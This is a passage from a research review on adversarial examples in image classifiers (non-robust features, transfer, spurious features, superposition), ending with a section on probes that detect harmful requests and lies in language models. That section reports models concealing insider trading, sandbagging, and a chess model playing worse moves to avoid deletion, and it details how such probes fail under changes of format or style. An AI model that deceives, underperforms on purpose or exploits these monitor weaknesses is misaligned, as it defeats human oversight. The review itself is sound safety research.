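Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 noisy pictures, each black or white and some mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test picture. To fit a white picture labelled "black", the network has to distinguish it from other white pictures by pixel noise alone, so its output must change sharply between nearly identical pictures. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels,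 and the vulnerability did not appear when there was no label noise.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) also found that, among networks that fit their training data of handwritten digits perfectly, those trained on more wrong labels were easier to attack. This vulnerability is an ordinary training defect, and cleaner labels or earlier stopping would reduce it. It is unknown how much this defect contributes to the vulnerability of image classifiers trained on mostly correct labels.

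### Usefulness outside supervised learning

Li and colleagues question whether features that help only to predict labels should count as useful. A tiny sticker added to every training picture of a truck would predict "truck" perfectly, yet it has nothing to do with trucks. They propose that a useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three methods of learning without labels, in which networks match altered copies of a picture, fill in hidden parts of it, or remove noise from it.

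They trained networks by each method, and by ordinary supervised learning, on images built like the robustified and control datasets described above. They then used a linear probe on each network to predict the class, and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only for supervised learning.

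The finding narrows the original claim but does not contradict it, since Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label. Part of the gap may also come from how Li and colleagues made the pictures. Each non-robust picture starts from a random photograph and still looks like it. A method that trains without labels learns whatever makes up most of the picture, which here is the random photograph, and that is unrelated to the label. A low score may therefore be due more to non-robust features being faint, which everyone agrees on, than to their failing to predict the label.

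### Transfer between models

Transfer matters in practice because an attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can build adversarial examples on a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features in one network also fools the other. To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from those pictures were fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The explanation predicts this trend, though five architectures are a small sample. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit the same trend.

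An earlier study, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), had shown that adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. If each of two models has access to a different half of the features, an attack on one does not affect the other. The study also constructed data on which two models with access to the same features were both easy to attack, but with different changes to the input.

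Li and colleagues found a similar divide in practice. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The idea that any two good models learn similar non-robust features is therefore too broad, because the features a model learns depend on its training objective as well as its data.

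Attacks on robust features can transfer too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that examples made on a robust network fool standard networks more often than examples made on another standard network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found the same and suggests that adversarially trained networks respond to the object itself, which most classifiers use, so an attack that disrupts it works widely. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), however, examples transferred well only from one robust network to another, and standard networks were sensitive to regions of a picture that hardly overlapped. The results conflict on how well robust networks' examples fool standard ones, but both sets of results suggest that adversarial training makes networks more alike in their weaknesses.

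Transfer also provides only limited evidence about a network's internals. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange their internal activations differently. Any change to the input affects both networks' outputs equally, but a change made directly to one network's activations will probably not work on the other. The paper's experiments with image classifiers followed this pattern. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces transfer in toy models to similarities in how networks pack many features into few activations.

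Networks may also share weaknesses because they were built or trained in similar ways. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared classifiers that tell generated pictures from real ones. For one attack, transfer depended mostly on whether two detectors had the same architecture, and for another, mostly on whether they had the same pretraining and training data. Two detectors built on the same pretrained network could inherit either predictive features or blind spots from it, and adversarial examples could transfer between them in either case. Training a new network on the adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues did, can help distinguish the two cases, provided the new network does not start from the same pretrained weights.

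## Whether adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features

The experiments with relabelled pictures suggest that many adversarial examples alter features that predict the label on natural data. Some researchers go further and blame spurious features, which would give adversarial examples the same origin as mistakes about cows on beaches. Their argument has three premises:

1. Classifiers rely on features that are not core.
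2. Someone can change those features while the true label stays the same.
3. A small perturbation changes those features but not the core ones.

If all three hold, attacks succeed because of non-core features, and a classifier that used only core features would be safe. To conclude that spurious features are the source of the vulnerability, one must also assume that non-core features have no causal link to the label.

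### Attacks and the direction of causation

Schölkopf and colleagues base their version on the direction of causation. A causal mechanism gives the right output whatever anyone does to its inputs, so a classifier that has learned the mechanism should be hard to fool. Their example is a lender who uses people's debts and addresses to predict whether they will repay a loan. Applicants can raise their predicted chance of repayment by paying off debt or by moving to a richer neighbourhood. Paying off debt probably does make repayment more likely, so the new prediction is right. Moving probably doesn't, so applicants can game a prediction that uses their address.

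When the label causes the picture, no edit to the picture can change the true label in the way that paying off the debt could. Anticausal features are therefore as exposed to attack as spurious ones. If an attacker painted over a cow's outline in a photograph, the edit would remove a core feature, but the animal in front of the camera would still have been a cow. The outline is protected by the limit on the size of the attack, not by its causal relation to the label.

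Schölkopf and colleagues therefore expect adversarial examples to be harder to find when the inputs cause the label. The earlier *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) suggests that they might even be impossible in such tasks. The 2021 version drops "impossible" and adds in a footnote that attacks may still exploit flaws in the learned approximation of the mechanism. This is a large exception, because when people label photographs by looking at them, the picture causes the label and the classifier approximates their judgement. A tiny perturbation doesn't affect that judgement, so every adversarial example in such a task counts as a flaw in the approximation.

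Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, explain why predicting causes from effects might be fragile. Suppose a cause x produces an effect of 0.01x. Inferring the cause from the effect multiplies any error in the effect by 100, so a tiny change can greatly alter the prediction. If the effect were 100x instead, predicting the effect from the cause would be fragile. The argument also depends on the assumption that natural mechanisms are well behaved, and Kilbertus and colleagues accept that the inverses of some mechanisms are well behaved too.

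As a remedy, they propose searching through possible causes using a model of how causes produce effects. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render 3D objects from all angles until one rendering reproduces the picture. They prove that this search finds a valid cause whenever one exists, if the model is exact and the list of causes is finite. But an attacker's altered photograph might not match any rendering, so a practical system has to use the closest match, which the proof does not cover. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a related method, analysis by synthesis, as evidence that modelling the causal direction can help against attacks.

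### Content and style

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, blame the link between label and style. In their causal graph, content C covers the causes of a picture X that matter for the task, and style S covers all its other causes. Only content influences the label Y. An attacker computes a perturbation E from the picture, the label and the network's weights θ, and adds it to the picture to get X̃, which the network receives:

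C → Y

C → X ← S

(X, Y, θ) → E

(X, E) → X̃

Content and style are independent in this graph, but they are correlated among pictures that look the same. Suppose a black cow darkens a picture by one step, a cloud does too, and each is independently present half the time. If a picture is one step darker than it would be with neither, and there is a cloud, then there is no cow. Zhang, Gong and colleagues call this link between style and label a spurious correlation, and conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely on it too much.

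The graph gives this conclusion little support. In it, style and content (clouds and cows, for example) are unrelated across all pictures, so a feature that depended only on style would not predict the label. Non-robust features do predict the label on natural data, so in this graph they must carry some content. Zhang, Gong and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that perturbations act on style, reasoning that a change in content would alter people's judgement as well as the network's output. But if "style" means whatever people don't notice, the perturbation changes style by definition.

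Their defence adds a term to adversarial training that trains a second linear classifier to predict the label of both attacked and unaltered pictures. This classifier uses a part of the network's representation that the main classifier does not use, which stands in for style. On CIFAR-10, the term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.6% to 51.6% when added to adversarial training, and from 52.5% to 54.1% when added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. In a smaller network trained without TRADES, it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.6% to 80.4%. The gains are compatible with the causal account, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues don't show that this part of the representation contains style, and an additional training task could help for other reasons.

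### Non-robust features on natural data

Non-robust features are more stable than backgrounds. What networks learned from the relabelled pictures also helped them classify photographs collected later. The features' correlation with the label fails when an attacker alters the image, but unlike the link between cows and grass, it need not fail in a new place or year.

These features also do not have to be spurious in the strict sense. A faint pattern in the pixels may come from the texture of a cat's fur, in which case it is an effect of the label, even though nobody would mention it when explaining what a cat is. The first premise can therefore be true of a classifier that uses no spurious features.

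The third premise is doubtful because a classifier has no direct access to a cow's outline. It uses numbers computed from the pixels, and a perturbation can change those numbers while a person can still see the outline. A robust feature may be a combination of many non-robust ones, as Crawford and colleagues argued. Feature contamination can also make networks respond to features unrelated to the label, which would give an attacker something else to manipulate.

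### The attacker's budget

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on spurious features. An attacker can change an input only by a limited amount, and a classifier that uses more features can force the attacker to spread that change more thinly. If vulnerability came from spurious features, training that reduces vulnerability should instead make a classifier rely on them less.

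Let c be a core feature and s a spurious one, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. The label is Y = c + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. One predictor uses c alone, and the other uses (c + s)/2. Without an attack, their squared errors are 1 and 1.05, so the predictor that uses c alone is better.

Now let an attacker change the features by a total length of at most 0.5. Against the first predictor, the attacker spends everything on c and moves the prediction by 0.5. Against the second, the best attack changes each feature by 0.35, which moves the prediction by only 0.35. If σ² is the squared error without an attack and a is how far the attack can move the prediction, Moayeri and colleagues' formula gives a squared error under attack of

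σ² + 2·√(2/π)·σ·a + a².

| Situation | Error using c | Error using (c + s)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 1.05 |
| Total length of the change at most 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| Each feature may change by up to 0.5 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| No attack, and s no longer correlates with c | 1 | 1.5 |

Under the limit on total length, the spurious feature improves adversarial robustness but makes the predictor worse when the correlation disappears. This robustness advantage disappears when the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, because the attacker can then change s without changing c any less. The advantage returns if s varies on a larger scale. If the values of s were three times as large and its weight a third as large, the same attack would raise the second predictor's error only to 1.71.

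The best predictor under attack may be neither of these two. Under the limit on total length, it gives s some weight. Under the limit on each feature, it gives s no weight unless s varies on a scale more than about 1.1 times that of c. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features.

### Backgrounds in adversarially trained networks

To see whether this happens in image classifiers, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half had trained against attacks that limit the total length of the change to an image, and half against attacks that limit the change to each colour value. Using ImageNet-9, which places objects on new backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than in standard networks for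 nine of the ten networks trained with the length limit, but for only five of the ten trained with the limit on each value. One network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its standard counterpart lost 9.7%.

On Waterbirds, the researchers retrained only the last layer of each network. An unusual background hurt all ten length-limited networks, and six of the other ten, more than it hurt their standard counterparts. The results match the theory in that the length limit had the more consistent effect.

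Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under each shift by its accuracy on ImageNet. For blur, noise and similar corruptions, this ratio was about the same for all the networks. For ObjectNet, which contains photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. They attribute the lower ratio to broken spurious correlations. But ObjectNet also has unusual rotations and viewpoints, so the tests that change only the background are better evidence about spurious features.

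Moayeri and colleagues also gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight tint, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five. Standard networks trained on these pictures were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably, provided the test pictures had the same correlation. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlation was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The tint narrows the choice to five classes, and an attacker who uses part of the allowed perturbation to hide it has less left for altering the object. The researchers call the example contrived, but it shows that a spurious feature can help protect a classifier from attack.

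Their results refute the general claim that relying on spurious features makes networks vulnerable to attack. But as Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge, backgrounds and tints may differ from the features that small perturbations exploit, so relying on other spurious features could still make networks vulnerable.

### Correcting for backgrounds during training

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, try to remove harmful reliance on backgrounds from adversarial training. They start from a method called UIAT. Besides attacking a picture, UIAT makes small changes to it that increase the network's confidence in the right class, and uses the result as a target for the attacked version. They found that these helpful changes shift the network's attention towards the background.

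Their method, HICAT, computes the network's class scores for the background alone and subtracts a share of them from the target:

corrected scores = scores − w × background scores.

The share w is meant to be near 0 when the background helps and near 1 when it misleads. Their earlier method, DHAT, always subtracts the full background scores, which is too crude because the effect of a background depends on the class. When they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell a lot for some classes and stayed about the same or rose for others.

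| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.9% | 52.2% | 62.6% | 40.2% |
| DHAT | 84.0% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 41.7% |
| HICAT | 85.9% | 54.6% | 67.1% | 42.9% |

HICAT is two to three percentage points more accurate under attack than UIAT. If the gain comes from how HICAT treats backgrounds, then backgrounds account for a small part of the vulnerability left after adversarial training, since the CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies 45% of attacked pictures.

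Even that is uncertain, because HICAT's method for setting w is poor at identifying misleading backgrounds. Luo and colleagues compare a network's confidence in the right class before and after covering the object with noise, and count the background as harmful only if the confidence rises. Covering a cow on a beach would normally lower the confidence in "cow", so the beach would count as helpful or neutral even if it was misleading the network. The gain may therefore come from something other than removing misleading backgrounds.

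### Superposition

A rival explanation of adversarial vulnerability doesn't require spurious features. Networks appear to represent more features than their layers have dimensions, where a layer's dimensions are the separate numbers that make up its activations. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, but a 20-dimensional space can hold at most 20 directions that are all at right angles to each other. If a layer of that size stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

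If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ·(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If a natural picture contains only three of them, each at strength 1, they change the reading by at most 0.3. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 changes it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if feature j had appeared at full strength. Raising feature j itself by 0.1 would change the reading by only 0.1.

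Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues (2022) that this interference causes adversarial examples. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then tried to reconstruct the originals. Interference does less harm when features are seldom active together, so networks trained on sparser data store more features. Across 30 networks trained on data of different sparsity, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

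In real networks, nobody can set the amount of superposition directly or even measure it. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoder did better at this on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128.

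Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but say they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability it causes in real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that differences between the networks other than superposition could affect how well an autoencoder reconstructs their activations. For example, adversarial training might make activations more predictable from one another without changing how much the features overlap.

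*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, so networks can also become more robust in other ways. The study estimated the number of features in a layer from how evenly activity was spread across an autoencoder's features. Adversarial training as much as doubled this estimate in tasks with two classes and cut it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while late layers gained up to four times as many. These estimates also depend on the quality of the autoencoder.

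### Interference between classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which the true label can be calculated after any change to the input. The input lists pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the true class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and computes a score for each class from them. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the true class.

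Attacks succeeded when m was smaller than k and the classes shared directions. When m equalled k, each class had its own direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With m fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes rose.

The networks were over 95% accurate on ordinary inputs but still vulnerable to adversarial ones. Every input in this task is a cause of the label, so the vulnerability arose without any spurious features. This is a counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples are impossible when inputs cause the label. It is consistent with Schölkopf and colleagues' footnote about approximation, since a linear network with too few dimensions cannot track the total for every class separately.

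Stevinson and colleagues also derived the most effective small change for moving an input from class j to class t. It is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_j),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_t and w_j are the weights that compute the two class scores. Attacks found by search pointed in nearly this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the source. The same formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this shape, even one without superposition. The experiments that varied m and k are better evidence.

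How the classes overlapped also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on real images, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the last layer's weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the true one and the target. For example, an attack that makes a truck look like a car might also raise the score for "ship" and lower it for "horse". The table shows how well the predictions matched real attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

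| Width of the narrow layer | Accuracy without attack | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The explanation works best for networks that are too inaccurate to be useful. Attacks also succeeded on the most accurate network, but the overlap between classes in its last layer predicted little about those attacks. Interference in earlier layers might explain more, but measuring it would require identifying the features there. Strong weight decay can make a network without a narrow layer resemble one that has it. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay in such a network, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlap and the attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

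Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. That weakness may be superposition in a network with too few dimensions for its features, and something else in another network.

### Non-robust features in superposition

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the data determine whether a feature is non-robust, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. The results with relabelled pictures don't show which account is right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks exploiting interference contain traces of many useful features, which a new network could also learn from.

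Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 features designated as robust and multiplied by 6, and 70 designated as non-robust and multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two sparsest levels, a network with standard training kept all 100 features.

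The match is exact, but the experiment's design made it likely. The attacks could have a length of about 1, while a non-robust feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could erase or fake any of them. Each non-robust feature also contributed very little to the reconstruction the network had to produce. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently made networks drop more features in that range. Elimadi also acknowledges that the toy task only approximates the original idea. The task has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means small in magnitude, whereas the features Ilyas and colleagues described also predict a class.

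## What detectors of harmful requests and of lies learn

Few natural collections of labelled lies or harmful requests exist, so researchers take harmful and harmless examples from different sources, or prompt a model to lie in some cases and be honest in others. A detector can then learn to rely on any feature that differs between the two groups, rather than on harm or deception itself.

### Probes for harmful requests

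Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of seven language models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

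| Harmful training set | Held-out prompts, same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests that the probe flagged. A probe that labeled every request harmless would score 0% on both and 100% on Dolly. Low scores could therefore result from a threshold that was too high for the new data, even if the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

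The threshold does not explain all of the failures, however. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, six of the seven probes flagged a smaller share of the harmful HarmBench requests than of the harmless Dolly prompts. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B, for example, flagged 0.5% of the HarmBench requests and 5.4% of the Dolly prompts. After training on BeaverTailsEval, three of the seven probes also flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests than of the harmless prompts.

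In one of several experiments on what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues tested a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts from the training sources, usually above 95%. A probe can therefore score high on such prompts without recognising harm, but this doesn't show that the probes used the same words.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, most of the false alarms disappeared. On AdvBench, the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 79% of them before paraphrasing and 4% after. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned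 "instructional patterns", meaning the way the requests were phrased.

The replacement words may still have suggested the original harm. GPT-4o was told to choose words that look or sound like the ones they replace, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A language model might well represent such an odd phrase much as it represents the crime, and paraphrasing would remove this resemblance along with the sentence structure. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would help to separate the two explanations. If the probes stopped flagging those too, phrasing would be the more likely cause.

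The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a request was harmful, the models were right about at least 96.5% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could recognise the harm, so the failure came from what the probes learned from the activations.

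### Questions and commands

The probes may have done worst after training on ForbiddenQuestions because they learned to treat questions as harmful, a possibility that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. As its name suggests, ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The test data roughly reverses this pattern. AdvBench contains commands, such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", and so does most of HarmBench, while Dolly includes many plain questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. Being a question would then indicate harm in training and harmlessness in testing, which would make it an anticorrelated feature, like colour in Coloured MNIST.

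This is an inference from examples of the prompts, not a result of the experiments. It would explain why some probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that flagged every question would have had a higher false alarm rate on Dolly than the 5% to 11% observed. It also doesn't apply to the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, since both datasets consist mainly of commands. Rewriting the AdvBench commands as questions with the same content would test the idea directly.

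A probe for a different property, whether a language model is being tested or dealing with a real user, did fail mainly because of format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), researchers rewrote real users' prompts in the format of a benchmark, such as multiple choice, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. After training on data in which format was unrelated to the label, the probe classified the prompts correctly.

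### Training on many sources

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only one harmful and one harmless dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests and attempts to hijack a language model. With all the datasets represented in training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out prompts. The AUROC was 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. This failure is much milder than the one Wang and colleagues found, and the probes' ranking of prompts did not reverse overall.

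For this test Fomin merged two closely related datasets. Eleven of the resulting 17 were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognised one of these would also know the label. The activations made this easy, as a separate classifier could name a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder and calculated a retention score for each feature j:

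rⱼ = min over datasets i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A score near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A feature for email formatting might score near 0 because it indicates harmlessness only when the training data include ordinary office emails. A negative score means the weight changes sign. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were dataset-specific shortcuts.

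*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier work found these shortcuts did not causally account for the drop. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and projecting out the directions that identify a dataset all failed to close the gap. Datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts also showed a large gap, so the failure does not require a shortcut from the dataset's identity to a single label.

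The choice of training data can make some shortcuts useless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes evidently learned something beyond vocabulary, because on types of prompt left out of training, probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text reached 0.73.

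The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts. Their AUROCs there were 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but are not, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. The appearance of harm is still a useful feature on OR-Bench, but less so than on XSTest.

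Tsatsos also shows that a badly placed threshold can make a detector miss most harmful prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, although harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. Badly placed thresholds may also explain some of the very low accuracies in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### Probes for deception

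In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published probes for detecting deception in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained one of them on factual statements presented as the model's own replies, under instructions to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The probe learned to classify which instruction the model had received from the model's activations. Its training data excluded the last few words of each statement, so it could not just classify the statements as true or false.

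They tested their probes on situations in which the model hid insider trading, played a deceptive role, or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on unrelated chats, the main probe appeared to catch at least 95% of deceptive responses. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

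Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that the probe responded much more to honest answers in situations where deception was possible than to unrelated chats. They suggested that it partly detects text about deception. The probe also responded to honest confessions of earlier deception. Detecting this topic helps to separate deceptive answers from ordinary chats, but not from honest answers that are also about deception.

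Later tests found much worse transfer between kinds of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on unaltered data, but that these scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) compared probes for eight language model behaviours and found that the AUROC of the deception probes fell the most when the domain of the data changed.

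### Rankings that reverse

A small test in August 2026 found that deception probes can rank new cases in reverse. It used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three of Apollo's datasets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Each probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. Each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out responses from the training dataset, but the mean over all 30 transfers to another dataset was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

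The role-play responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. This difference in format alone cannot reverse the ranking of honest and deceptive answers, because it applies to both kinds of sandbagging answers and shifts all their scores together. A reversal requires a feature that differs between honest and deceptive answers within each dataset, but in opposite directions.

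Suppose a probe's score is d + 2s, where d is +1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, and s is a stylistic feature that equals d in training.

| Data | Score of deceptive answers | Score of honest answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| New data, s is +1 for every answer | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| New data, s has the opposite sign | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| New data, s is +1 for every answer and d is absent | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

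If the style feature stops varying, deception still determines the probe's ranking. If there is also no common deception feature, the AUROC falls to 0.5. It falls below 0.5 only when a feature the probe uses is anticorrelated with deception.

The August test did not identify that feature. It might be how elaborate the answers are, if deceptive answers are more elaborate than honest ones in role-play but plainer in sandbagging. The five models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they all processed the same text, written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The small models were processing another model's deception, and their activations may differ from those of a model that is itself deceiving someone.

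*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal and a possible reason for it. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with Apollo's pair of instructions and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own responses. The AUROC was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected by chance, on one dataset in which the model is pressured to deny facts it has learned.

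In one example, the model had to speak for the aircraft maker Boeing and chose truth over loyalty, but the probe flagged its answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to whether the model does what its role requires. Because honesty would depart from the role in this scenario, such a probe could give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. This is a hypothesis based on individual responses, since nobody varied the role and the lie independently.

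### Anthropic's fine-tuned detectors

Many probes learn from text that the language model did not write itself, which might teach them the wrong features. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by collecting lies that models told of their own accord under pressure. They asked a model a question neutrally to establish what it believed, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions, which GPT-5 then checked. A chess program, for example, chose a worse move after reading that a high rating would lead to its deletion.

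Hopkins and colleagues used about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings to fine-tune and test Gemma 3 models on whether they had lied. Fine-tuning adjusted the weights of the language model itself, instead of training a probe on top. They trained on half of the lie types and held out the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC on the trained types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

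The pattern of transfer between types of lie gives a clue to what the detectors had learned. Training on cases where the model denied being able to make pictures out of text characters helped them detect deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve a pretended lack of ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreeing with the user in cases of flattery. The pattern supports this, but the researchers did not edit the suspected features to see whether the detectors' answers changed.

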